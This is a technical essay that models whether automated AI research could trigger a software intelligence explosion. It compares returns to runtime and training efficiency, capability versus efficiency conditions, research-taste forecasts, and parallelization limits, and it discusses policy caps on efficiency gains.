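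More of the existing estimates of r exceed the threshold when it is 0.5 instead of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published central estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. All three are well above 0.5, but the chess estimate is below 1. The range for chess, 0.53 to 1.12, also stays above 0.5, although Davidson and Houlden's range for AI software starts at 0.4.

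Tadepalli himself rejects the idea that quantity can make up for missing capability. Even if it can, halving the threshold is justified only if runtime efficiency improves as fast as training efficiency. The estimates of r for AI come from data on training, so they cannot show whether it does.

### The condition when each channel has its own returns

Let r_runtime be the number of times runtime efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and r_training the same for training efficiency. When research labor grows steadily, each doubling of it leads to r_runtime doublings of runtime efficiency and r_training doublings of training efficiency. A doubling of runtime efficiency doubles research labor once, and a doubling of training efficiency doubles it c times. Progress therefore accelerates if:

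r_runtime + c × r_training > 1

If the two returns are equal, this reduces to the earlier condition, r > 1 ÷ (1 + c).

The shortcut of following one doubling around the loop still gives the right answer when two stocks grow at different speeds. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of several fields of research that speed one another up. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the model's test for acceleration uses a matrix showing how strongly each stock affects the growth of every other. Acceleration requires the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system reinforces itself, to exceed 1. For two kinds of efficiency that multiply to give research labor, the test reduces to the sum above.

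If r_runtime is 0.6, r_training is 0.5 and c is 1, neither channel can sustain an explosion alone, but the sum is 1.1. A doubling of research labor raises runtime efficiency by a factor of 1.52 and training efficiency by a factor of 1.41. Together these multiply research labor by 2.14, slightly more than the original doubling.

The three cases look quite different over time. If λ is 1 in both channels:

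- With runtime gains alone, each doubling of research labor takes 1.6 times as long as the last.
- With training gains alone, each takes twice as long as the last.
- With both, each eventually takes about 94 percent as long as the last.

At that rate, research labor has to double 11 times, growing about 2,000-fold, before its doubling time halves. Crossing the threshold by a small margin turns a slowdown into nearly steady exponential growth, while a sudden explosion would need a sum well above 1.

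The next table shows how much the results depend on c. The row for c = 0 represents models that count only the number of copies, and at c = 0.8 the two channels in this example just break even.

| c | Threshold for r if both efficiencies track one stock | Sum when r_runtime is 0.6 and r_training is 0.5 | Yearly growth in research effort by MacAskill and Moorhouse's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 times |
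| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 8 times |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1 | 16 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 25 times |
| 1.18 | 0.46 | 1.19 | 38 times |

The estimates of c from language models and from the board game fall on opposite sides of 0.8. In a case this close, uncertainty about c alone leaves the outcome undecided.

### How far the trade-off stretches

The constant c also has to stay the same over a wide range. Villalobos found that combining several techniques lets a developer trade training compute against runtime compute over two to three orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, adding more of one saves less and less of the other. Three orders of magnitude is about 10 doublings, while Davidson and Houlden's three years of progress would take 24 doublings.

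Erdil and Besiroglu answer this well by pointing out that the trade-off only has to work while the ratio of T to I stays within a certain range. Suppose c is 1 and the trade-off works as long as T is between 1 and 100 times I. A developer with 100 units of training compute and 1 of runtime compute can get the same output from 10 units of each. If it then cuts runtime compute from 10 units to 0.1, output falls 100-fold. It now has a tenth of its original compute of both kinds and a hundredth of its original output. The ratio is 100 again, so the developer can repeat the process. Reversing these steps shows that output keeps rising with the square of compute, even though no trade goes outside the range.

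On fixed chips, this answer works only if the two efficiencies improve roughly in step. They do in the example with returns of 0.6 and 0.5, where runtime efficiency gains one extra doubling on training efficiency for every 11 doublings of research labor, so the ratio hardly changes. If training efficiency rose a thousandfold while runtime efficiency stayed the same, the developer could use up the whole span. Further training gains would then help less and less, and c would shrink.

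Erdil and Besiroglu expect the trade-off to break down eventually, even inside the band. Any product takes some minimum amount of compute to make, and they note that no system could generate an original token with less than about one FLOP. Even a small model with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion FLOP per token, so that limit is far off. A closer limit is the point where more training stops improving performance on the task. They conclude that increasing returns last for "some number of doublings", but don't estimate how many for AI research. An explosion near the threshold would end well before c reached zero. In the example, it would start to fade once c dropped below 0.8.

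### Moving researchers between the channels

The condition assumes that research labor is available to both channels. A developer has to divide its researchers between them, but a fixed division does not change the threshold. Giving 30 percent of the researchers to one channel, for example, slows that channel by a constant factor, but the condition depends only on how growth rates change as software improves.

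Suppose a developer has split its researchers evenly between training and runtime efficiency, c is 1, and both efficiencies are improving at the same rate. The developer then moves to a 90–10 split in favor of runtime research. If λ is 1, runtime efficiency improves 1.8 times as fast as before and training efficiency a fifth as fast, so research labor at first grows at the same rate as before. If λ is 0.5, meaning that extra researchers in one area partly duplicate each other's work, the move slows the growth of research labor by about 10 percent. Moving everyone to runtime research would remove the training term, so the sum in the example would drop from 1.1 to 0.6 and progress would fizzle.

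Past shifts of this kind can also distort estimates of the two returns. Suppose a company's research staff doubles while the share working on runtime efficiency rises from 10 to 20 percent, so the runtime team quadruples. If runtime efficiency doubles 1.2 times over the same period, dividing by the single doubling of the whole staff gives an r_runtime of 1.2. The true figure is 0.6, because the runtime team doubled twice. The estimate for training is too low, but by a smaller amount, because the training team grew only 1.8-fold. A true r_training of 0.5 would look like 0.42. With c at 1, an analyst would calculate a sum of about 1.6 instead of 1.1.

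Automation itself may shift effort in this way. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results take few resources to verify, such as making inference more efficient. They contrast this with designing new model architectures, where testing an idea takes far more. If AI systems sped up only runtime research, training efficiency would still improve at the pace human researchers could manage, but it would no longer be part of the feedback loop, so the developer would again have to rely on r_runtime alone.

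The value of progress in only one channel depends on whether the two channels multiply. Cunningham and colleagues consider an algorithm with two necessary parts, whose total compute is the sum of what each part uses, and suppose that AI can improve only one part. If both parts use the same amount of compute at first, reducing one part's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency, however good the AI is. Progress comes in a "growth spurt" and then stalls until AI can improve the other part too.

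## The view that both channels are needed and neither can replace the other

Research may have several necessary parts, and AI may be able to do only some of them. If so, no number of extra copies would make up for the parts it cannot do. Tadepalli illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If research labor is a single quantity, as in the standard model, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he models research as a range of different tasks instead.

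In his model, a software intelligence explosion requires AI both to take over new research tasks fast enough and to become cheaper or better fast enough at the tasks it already does. Rapid progress on one does not make up for slow progress on the other.

### Research as a set of complementary tasks

Tadepalli assumes a fixed number of human researchers, L, and a fixed stock of chips for running AI. Humans can do every research task. Two quantities describe what AI can do:

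- Capability, α (alpha), is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is the research output that one unit of runtime compute produces on those automated tasks.

Multiplying efficiency by the stock of chips gives X, the amount of AI labor, which he measures in human researcher equivalents.

The tasks are complements, so a shortage of work on one holds back the whole project. The constant σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If σ is 0, the project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. Tadepalli assumes that σ is below 1, so some substitution is possible but a severe shortage still limits the result.

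The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. If the developer divides its humans and chips among the tasks in the best way, then:

research output = 1 ÷ (α² ÷ X + (1 − α)² ÷ L)

This formula applies as long as each automated task gets more labor than each human-only task. When there is too little AI labor for that, humans also work on the automated tasks, and output is L + X. The table applies these rules to a developer with 100 human researchers, who would produce 100 units of research without AI.

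| AI labor (X) | Half of tasks automated | 90 percent automated | 99 percent automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 360 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 9,300 | 93,000 |
| 10 million | 400 | 10,000 | 910,000 |

Output becomes very large only when both AI labor and the automated share of tasks are high. With half the tasks automated, a 10,000-fold increase in AI labor raises output by only about 10 percent. With 1,000 units of AI labor, going from 90 to 99 percent automation adds almost nothing to output.

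### Deriving the two conditions

Two constants link capability and efficiency to A, the quality of AI software:

- η (eta) is the efficiency elasticity. A 1 percent rise in A raises output per unit of compute on automated tasks by η percent.
- μ (mu) is the capability elasticity. A 1 percent rise in A shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ percent.

The conditions for an explosion follow in four steps:

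1. The chips are fixed, so AI labor grows only through efficiency, and X is proportional to A^η. Research output cannot exceed the total supply of labor, L + X.
2. The human-only share, 1 − α, equals A^(−μ). As it shrinks, humans concentrate on the remaining tasks, and each of those tasks gets 1 ÷ (1 − α) times as much human labor as before. If σ were 0, output could rise by the same factor and no further. With σ above 0, extra work on automated tasks makes up for some of the shortage, so the ceiling on output is L ÷ (1 − α)^(1÷(1−σ)). This ceiling rises in proportion to A^(μ÷(1−σ)).
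3. In the long run, output grows at the rate of whichever limit rises more slowly. It is therefore proportional to A^m, where m is the smaller of η and μ ÷ (1 − σ).
4. Using this output as E in the law of motion, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λm−β). Growth accelerates only if λm is greater than β.

Since m is the smaller of the two numbers, both of these conditions must hold:

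- Efficiency condition: λη > β
- Capability condition: λμ > (1 − σ)β

Each condition is equivalent to a return to research effort exceeding 1. The efficiency returns, λη ÷ β, are the number of times AI labor doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The capability returns, λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β), are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles in that case. The outcome depends on the smaller of the two returns. If capability returns are 0.8, for example, progress fizzles whether efficiency returns are 1.2 or 12.

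If only the efficiency condition holds, AI labor becomes abundant but the human-only tasks shrink too slowly. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol's observation that slowly improving activities take up a growing share of total costs. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, reviews several models of automated research in which such tasks limit growth. In Tadepalli's model, the human-only share also never reaches zero, but an explosion is still possible because the share can shrink fast enough. In Davidson and colleagues' model of the wider economy, bottlenecks likewise do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

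If only the capability condition holds, AI can do more and more of the research, but the developer has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without these gains, the AI workforce stays the same size while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows as it would with a fixed number of humans.

### Where training gains fit

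Tadepalli's two conditions do not correspond exactly to training and runtime efficiency. If a better model writes better code for the same amount of compute, he counts that as a gain in efficiency rather than capability, because AI could already do the task. He counts a gain in capability only when AI can do a task it could not do before.

Training gains can therefore contribute to both conditions, and could in principle meet both on their own. If a developer uses a training gain to build a stronger model, that model may do some research tasks for the first time and many old ones better. A pure runtime gain, such as storing each parameter in fewer bits, contributes only to efficiency, so a developer who made only runtime gains would always fail the capability condition.

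These definitions are also compatible with the view that the two channels multiply. The amount of AI labor on an automated task could be the number of copies times the quality of each copy's work. If runtime gains raise the number and training gains raise the quality, the efficiency condition is the same as in the multiplying view, r_runtime + c × r_training > 1. An explosion would also require AI to take over human-only tasks fast enough. Tadepalli does not state this combined view, but it is consistent with his model.

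It also means that he keeps part of the assumption he objects to, because he still treats a large amount of adequate work within each automated task as equal to a small amount of outstanding work. He considers this more plausible for a single task than for research as a whole. That seems right for fixing bugs, but less so for choosing a research direction, where a thousand mediocre suggestions may be worth less than one good one.

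Another simplification is to assume that AI is equally efficient at every task it can do. In practice, AI might at first manage a difficult task only by making many attempts, using far more compute than it needs for easier tasks. The share of tasks that are automated could then rise quickly while the newest ones used much of the available compute.

### A large acceleration can come first

The two conditions describe what happens as A becomes very large, so they do not show which shortage limits research today. If one frontier developer's chips could already support millions of expert-level researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, human-only tasks limit research for now, even if efficiency has the lower returns in the long run.

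For example, suppose a developer has 1,000 units of AI labor for each human researcher, σ is 0.61, and AI can do 26 percent of research tasks. Tadepalli's general formula then gives about 2.2 times the output of the humans alone. A tenfold gain in efficiency would raise that output by less than half a percent. Automating half the tasks instead would raise output to 5.8 times that of the humans alone.

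In this example, research output could grow a few hundredfold before AI labor became scarce. During that growth, progress would accelerate as long as capability returns stayed above 1, even if efficiency returns were below 1. With capability returns of 3.45 (Tadepalli's central estimate) and λ at 0.5, a 300-fold rise in research output would make software progress more than seven times as fast. Efficiency returns below 1 would therefore prevent acceleration from sustaining itself indefinitely, but could still allow a very large temporary acceleration.

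Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe this early situation by comparing research to picking apples. AI agents are like cheap, plentiful robots that can reach only the lower branches. They quickly find the improvements within their reach, and running more copies then adds very little until a better model arrives. Self-improvement sustains itself only if each generation of AI improves the next by more than the last one did.

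Their evidence includes a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Muon, a training method developed by a human contributor, cut the time by 21 percent, while two AI contributions cut it by about 1 percent each. But those results date from early 2026, and AI's role in research has been growing fast. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues report, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

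### Measuring how fast AI takes over tasks

To test the conditions, Tadepalli needs the growth rates of efficiency, the automated share and research input. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he infers the automated share from how long tasks take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon of frontier models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

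He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, so the share of research work it can automate depends on how much of that work consists of long tasks. Above a certain length, he assumes a Pareto tail, in which each doubling of length cuts the share of work in still longer tasks by the same proportion, set by a constant k. His central estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60 percent, of the work that still needs humans.

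The estimate of k comes from 96 tasks that METR timed people doing. Only 15 took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour gives a k of 0.52, which means each doubling of the horizon would automate only 30 percent of the remaining work. If the tail followed a Pareto distribution from one hour upward, the cutoff should make little difference. The data also include no tasks that take weeks or months, which matter most for the final stages of automation. Unlike much real research, METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring.

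Time horizons have grown partly because developers used more training compute, an increase that would be missing in an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips. Tadepalli therefore attributes 46 percent of the growth to software and counts only that share.

For efficiency, he combines one estimate from running costs with three from training, giving the running-cost estimate half the weight. For research input, he uses the growth in staff at frontier AI companies. This table converts his growth rates into doublings per year.

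| Input | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency on a fixed task | 1.33 doublings a year | 0.61 to 2.91 |
| Research staff | 1.24 doublings a year | 0.92 to 1.66 |
| Time horizon | 2.78 doublings a year | 2.27 to 3.40 |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| Tail constant, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

No direct estimate of σ exists for AI and human work on research tasks. The central value comes from an Epoch AI model of automation. The low end reflects *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which examined the related question of whether compute can replace research staff. Whitfill and Wu found that compute replaces staff either easily or not at all, depending on how they measured compute.

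### Both conditions hold in about half the simulations

The central estimates give these returns:

- Efficiency: 1.33 ÷ 1.24 = 1.07
- Capability: 1.31 × 0.46 × 2.78 ÷ (0.39 × 1.24) = 3.45, allowing for rounding, where 0.39 is 1 − σ

Each doubling of cumulative research input therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain progress. It also reduces the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling on research output about 11-fold. Even if σ were 0, the central capability returns would be about 1.35. If k or the software share were also low, they would fall below 1.

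Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a distribution based on its range.

| | Central estimate | Middle 95 percent of simulations | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 percent |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 percent |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49 percent |

Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. Only the capability condition held in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80 percent of the simulations.

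The rate of efficiency progress affects the result most. Learning it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a simulation produces an explosion, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

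Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the input distributions to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and sometimes only loosely related to what he needs. A modest change in one central estimate can change the result substantially. If efficiency progress were 20 percent slower than he assumes, with the same relative spread, about 36 percent of simulations would meet the efficiency condition, instead of 56 percent. If it were 20 percent faster, about 72 percent would. Every simulation also uses the same model, so the 49 percent does not account for the chance that the model is wrong.

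Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle holds up better, but it depends on inferring automation from time horizons. Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. The automated share rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, so the human-only share fell from 99 to 74 percent, or about one halving a year. Tadepalli's method implies 3.6 halvings a year. Using the slower pace with his other central estimates gives capability returns of about 0.96, slightly below his efficiency returns. Anthropic measures work that AI actually completes, which may lag behind what it could do, but this is still a more direct measure of research automation than a curve fitted to 15 long tasks. It makes the order of the two returns look much less certain.

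Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback loop without specifying how tasks combine. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Reports from AI engineers suggest about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising. In a note on this work, two of its co-authors, both METR researchers, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

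This result is compatible with Tadepalli's central estimates because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while Tadepalli asks whether it would be strong enough after AI had taken over much more of the research. Their approach avoids his assumptions about task lengths and substitution, but measuring today's feedback cannot show how strong it will become.

### What the model leaves out

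Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation, which some experts expect within a few years. If no human-only tasks were left, the ceiling in the second step of the derivation would disappear. Research output would be L + X, which in the long run grows in proportion to A^η, so the explosion condition would be λη > β. If A measures runtime efficiency, η is 1 and the condition becomes r > 1, the same as in the single-variable view. The share of Tadepalli's simulations that meet the explosion condition would rise only from 49 to 56 percent, because efficiency was already the more common obstacle.

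The model also leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Meeting both of his conditions may therefore not be enough. The high end of his range for research input, 1.66 doublings a year, counts experiment compute as an input alongside staff. Using that figure lowers the central estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8, below the threshold.

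Superhuman research judgment, which plays a large part in some other forecasts, counts only as an efficiency gain on tasks that humans can already do.

The data also come from different periods. The staff growth data cover roughly the time since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. If staff grew more slowly in the later period than over the whole period, the true efficiency returns would be higher than 1.07, and if staff grew faster, they would be lower. Because the central estimate is so close to 1, even a small mismatch could mean the true value is below 1.

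### Slowing efficiency gains as a policy

To prevent an explosion, a government would need to block only one of the two conditions, and Tadepalli suggests that it could concentrate on efficiency. At his central estimate, lowering efficiency returns by about 6 percent would bring them down to 1, and no amount of capability progress could then produce an explosion in his model. Capability returns would have to fall by about 71 percent to achieve the same result. If the government only wanted to slow the acceleration, any reduction in efficiency returns would help, but reducing capability returns would have no long-run effect until they fell below efficiency returns.

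Chan and colleagues' policy options include limits on how much capabilities can increase within a given period. In Tadepalli's model, moderate limits of this kind would not change whether an explosion eventually happens, but they could still matter in the early stage, when AI labor is abundant and human-only tasks hold research back. A cap on efficiency would do little at that stage and would not prevent the temporary acceleration.

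The 6 percent figure depends on the estimate of current efficiency returns. If those returns were really 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's range, a government would have to lower them by 60 percent, and if they were already below 1, it would not need a cap. Chan and colleagues say that to estimate returns to research effort, policymakers would need data on how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI. Companies do not publish enough of this information.

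A cap would also have to limit some improvements in model quality, because better work on an automated task counts as efficiency too. If regulators limited only reductions in compute per token, a developer could use training gains to make each copy do better research, and efficiency returns could stay above 1. Improvements in quality are harder to define and measure than reductions in compute per token.

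The inference also assumes a fixed stock of chips. AI labor is efficiency times chips, so doubling the chips used to run AI researchers would add as much AI labor as doubling efficiency. If runtime compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, AI labor would double about every nine months even without efficiency gains.

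## The view that better researchers matter more than additional ones

Tadepalli models better research judgment as an efficiency gain, equivalent to having more researchers of the same ability. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, models it as a separate variable. Its post *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts that any software intelligence explosion will come mainly from improvements in "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. On this view, a developer soon has as many additional researchers as it can use, and further progress then depends on better judgment, which comes from training.

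### Coding labor and research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gets research effort, its version of E, by multiplying research taste by experiment throughput, the rate at which the developer carries out experiments. It builds up the two factors as follows:

1. AI takes over more coding tasks as effective training compute rises. On those tasks, AI coding labor is the runtime compute assigned to it times its efficiency.
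2. The model takes roughly the square root of total coding labor to allow for duplicated work, so a hundred times as much labor counts as ten times as much.
3. Throughput combines the result with the compute for experiments. Neither can fully make up for a shortage of the other.
4. AI's research taste rises with effective training compute. The scale sets the median human researcher at 1 and the best at 3.7.

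Runtime compute therefore affects research only through coding labor, while taste depends on training alone. The model also has only one variable for software efficiency, defined in terms of training. An improvement in runtime efficiency alone would have the same effect as assigning more chips to the automated coders.

Even infinite coding labor would speed up experiments by only a finite factor, because compute for experiments would run short. The model's 90 percent interval for that factor is 2 to about 200. The table below uses 20, which is near the middle of the interval on a logarithmic scale, and the model's median values for everything else. It compares a gain in the number of coders with an equal gain in training efficiency, counting only the effect on taste.

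| Size of the gain | Research effort if coding labor rises this much | Research effort if training efficiency rises this much |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2.1 times | 3.1 times |
| 10,000 times | 3.9 times | 10 times |
| 1 million times | 6.1 times | 31 times |

The AI Futures Project contrasts its approach with that of Davidson and Houlden, who convert every improvement into a number of parallel workers. It considers this a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste.

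### Can taste alone sustain acceleration?

A "taste-only singularity" would occur if better taste kept progress accelerating without further gains in coding or compute. Suppose AI has automated all research and taste is proportional to A^m, where A is training efficiency. With throughput fixed, the model's law of motion makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(m−β). Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, and each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last.

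The December 2025 medians were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling would take about 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of simulations, the doublings got faster. Takeoff can still be quick without a taste-only singularity, because the full model also includes growing compute and better automated coders. With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 43 percent chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence in under three years.

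*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) mainly concerned coding, and moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) covered research taste, drawing on a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 performed as well as human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

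The next table combines each forecaster's median estimates with the December value of β. The taste slope is how quickly AI moves up the range of human taste as training improves, and the multiplier is how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's.

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Multiplier | Implied m | Length of each taste doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
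| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 times |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 times |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 times |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 times |

Modest disagreements about taste are enough to put the forecasters on opposite sides of the threshold. Their forecasts may also differ in other inputs, but the threshold is close enough that better measurements of taste could settle which side is right.

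In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used METR's estimates to calculate that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line puts its arrival in July or September 2027.

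The acceleration is strong evidence that AI is already speeding up research, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from taste. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more compute for experiments is a likely driver. He also thinks the data cannot show whether superhuman AI research would lead to AI that beats experts in other fields.

A large rise in research output does not require superhuman taste either. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) omits superhuman taste and uses 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. Most of its simulations still produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. However, they assume that compute keeps growing, so they do not show that more copies could sustain an explosion on fixed chips.

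### A limit on how many researchers can work at once

In the standard law of motion, doubling research labor speeds up progress by the same proportion whether the developer starts with 10 researchers or 10 billion. Trammell (2026) argues that this cannot hold at every scale. He makes the argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article summarizing his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

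Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and combine the results, because making the same discovery twice is mostly worthless. A factory, by contrast, can at least double its output when its inputs double, since it can make more of the same product. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory trying to improve its productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double that productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements.

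AI research has similar limits. Some computations in a training run or experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but do not make each one finish sooner. Researchers also need to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and split up among promising directions. They cannot avoid these problems by trying everything at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit.

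Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the standard model, meaning any tool or method that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. The supply of researchers or the ability to coordinate them, whichever is scarcer, limits research.

One way to express this is to suppose that the largest workforce the developer can use is proportional to A^h, while the actual workforce is proportional to A. There are then three main cases:

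- If h is at least 1, the limit rises as fast as the workforce, and the usual condition, λ > β, still applies.
- If h is below 1 but above β ÷ λ, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If h equals β ÷ λ, growth is faster than before automation but does not accelerate. Any lower value makes progress slow down.

With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, h has to exceed 0.72. If h were 0.85 and the limit applied from the start, progress would take almost three years, instead of 17 months, to become ten times as fast. An explosion in this model therefore still requires an r above 1, but that is no longer enough.

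Trammell does not claim that the limit will prevent or even delay an explosion. AI researchers can share code, experiment logs and entire contexts, so automation may bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. The limit would then matter only after the workforce had grown much larger. The limit also applies to the number of researchers, and he lists increases in their intelligence and taste as a separate way to speed up research.

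### A discount on the number of copies

Both arguments imply that research labor rises less than in proportion to the number of researchers. A simple way to write this is:

E ∝ (number of researchers)^φ × quality

The exponent φ (phi) is between 0 and 1. If φ is 1, ten times as many researchers supply ten times as much research labor. If it is 0.5, they supply about three times as much, and if it is 0, they add nothing. On fixed chips, the number of researchers rises with runtime efficiency. If quality rises as training efficiency to the power c, the condition for the multiplying view becomes:

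φ × r_runtime + c × r_training > 1

Suppose r_runtime is 1.2, r_training is 0.8 and c is 1.

| φ | Runtime term | Training term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.92 |

With no discount, runtime efficiency contributes more and could sustain an explosion alone. When φ is below 0.67, training efficiency contributes more. At φ = 0.5, neither could sustain an explosion alone, but the two together still could.

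The AI Futures Model implies that φ is low and falls as coding labor increases. In the earlier comparison of coders with training efficiency, φ is about 0.17 for the first hundredfold increase in coding labor and about 0.10 for the third.

The discount can also apply to training gains. If a better model produces the same ideas using less compute, the developer can run more copies, but each extra copy adds less than the last. Estimates of c based on the tradeoff between training and runtime compute measure this saving. If all training gains worked this way, φ would multiply both terms in the condition and training would gain no advantage. The case for quality depends on training also producing better ideas, which more copies of the old model would struggle to match.

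Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are often biased in the other direction because researchers calculate them from growth in human staff, which mostly reflects headcount. If φ was 0.5 for those teams, each doubling of staff supplied only half a doubling of quality-adjusted labor, so the true returns were twice the estimate. Correcting for this would double the training term in the condition. The runtime term would stay at its original estimate if φ were the same for AI copies as for human teams, because the correction and the discount would cancel out.

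But φ may well be lower for AI, because copies of one model share the same biases and a developer would have far more copies than any human team has members. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Dividing up a millionfold gain

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested, as reported by Davidson and Houlden, that a millionfold increase in effective compute from better software might give a developer 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. In Davidson and Houlden's example, 30,000 AIs that match top human experts and think at 30 times human speed would become 30 million AIs thinking at 120 times human speed. Each new AI would surpass a top expert by about three times the gap in ability between a top expert and a median one.

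Numbers and speed together account for a factor of 4,000. If the three gains multiplied to exactly one million, quality would account for the remaining factor of 250, but Greenblatt does not say in the estimate that they multiply this way.

The AI Futures Model's taste scale gives another estimate. If the best researcher's taste is 3.7 times the median, three more steps of that size make it 3.7³, or about 51, times as good. With φ at 0.5, 1,000 times as many copies contribute a factor of about 32, so quality contributes more than numbers. With φ at 1, numbers contribute about 20 times as much as quality. The two are equal when φ is about 0.57.

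The factor of 51 is speculative because the scale comes from differences between human researchers. The AI Futures Project's survey of 12 people supports the scale's shape within the human range, but nobody knows whether the pattern continues so far beyond that range.

### Searching in parallel

A developer with many mediocre researchers could ask each for an idea and keep the best one. An earlier AI Futures design document, *Pseudocode for the model*, represents taste in a similar way: a research team with taste T picks T experiments at random and runs the best one. In that model, a thousand copies that each suggested one experiment could match a single researcher with a taste of 1,000.

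The difficulty is recognizing the best experiment. The simulated team knows how much each experiment would improve efficiency and how long it would take, but a real team has to either judge that in advance, which itself requires taste, or test the candidates, which uses experiment compute. Parallel search therefore helps most where tests need little compute, as with small changes that make existing code run faster.

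Even if the team could always recognize the best idea, the gain from more copies would depend on how much ideas vary in value. Suppose the logarithm of an idea's value follows a bell curve, and an idea one standard deviation above the median is worth twice the median. The best of 10 ideas is then typically worth about 3 times the median, the best of 1,000 about 9 times, and the best of a million about 29 times. Going from 1,000 copies to a million makes the best idea only about 3 times as valuable, which corresponds to a φ of 0.16.

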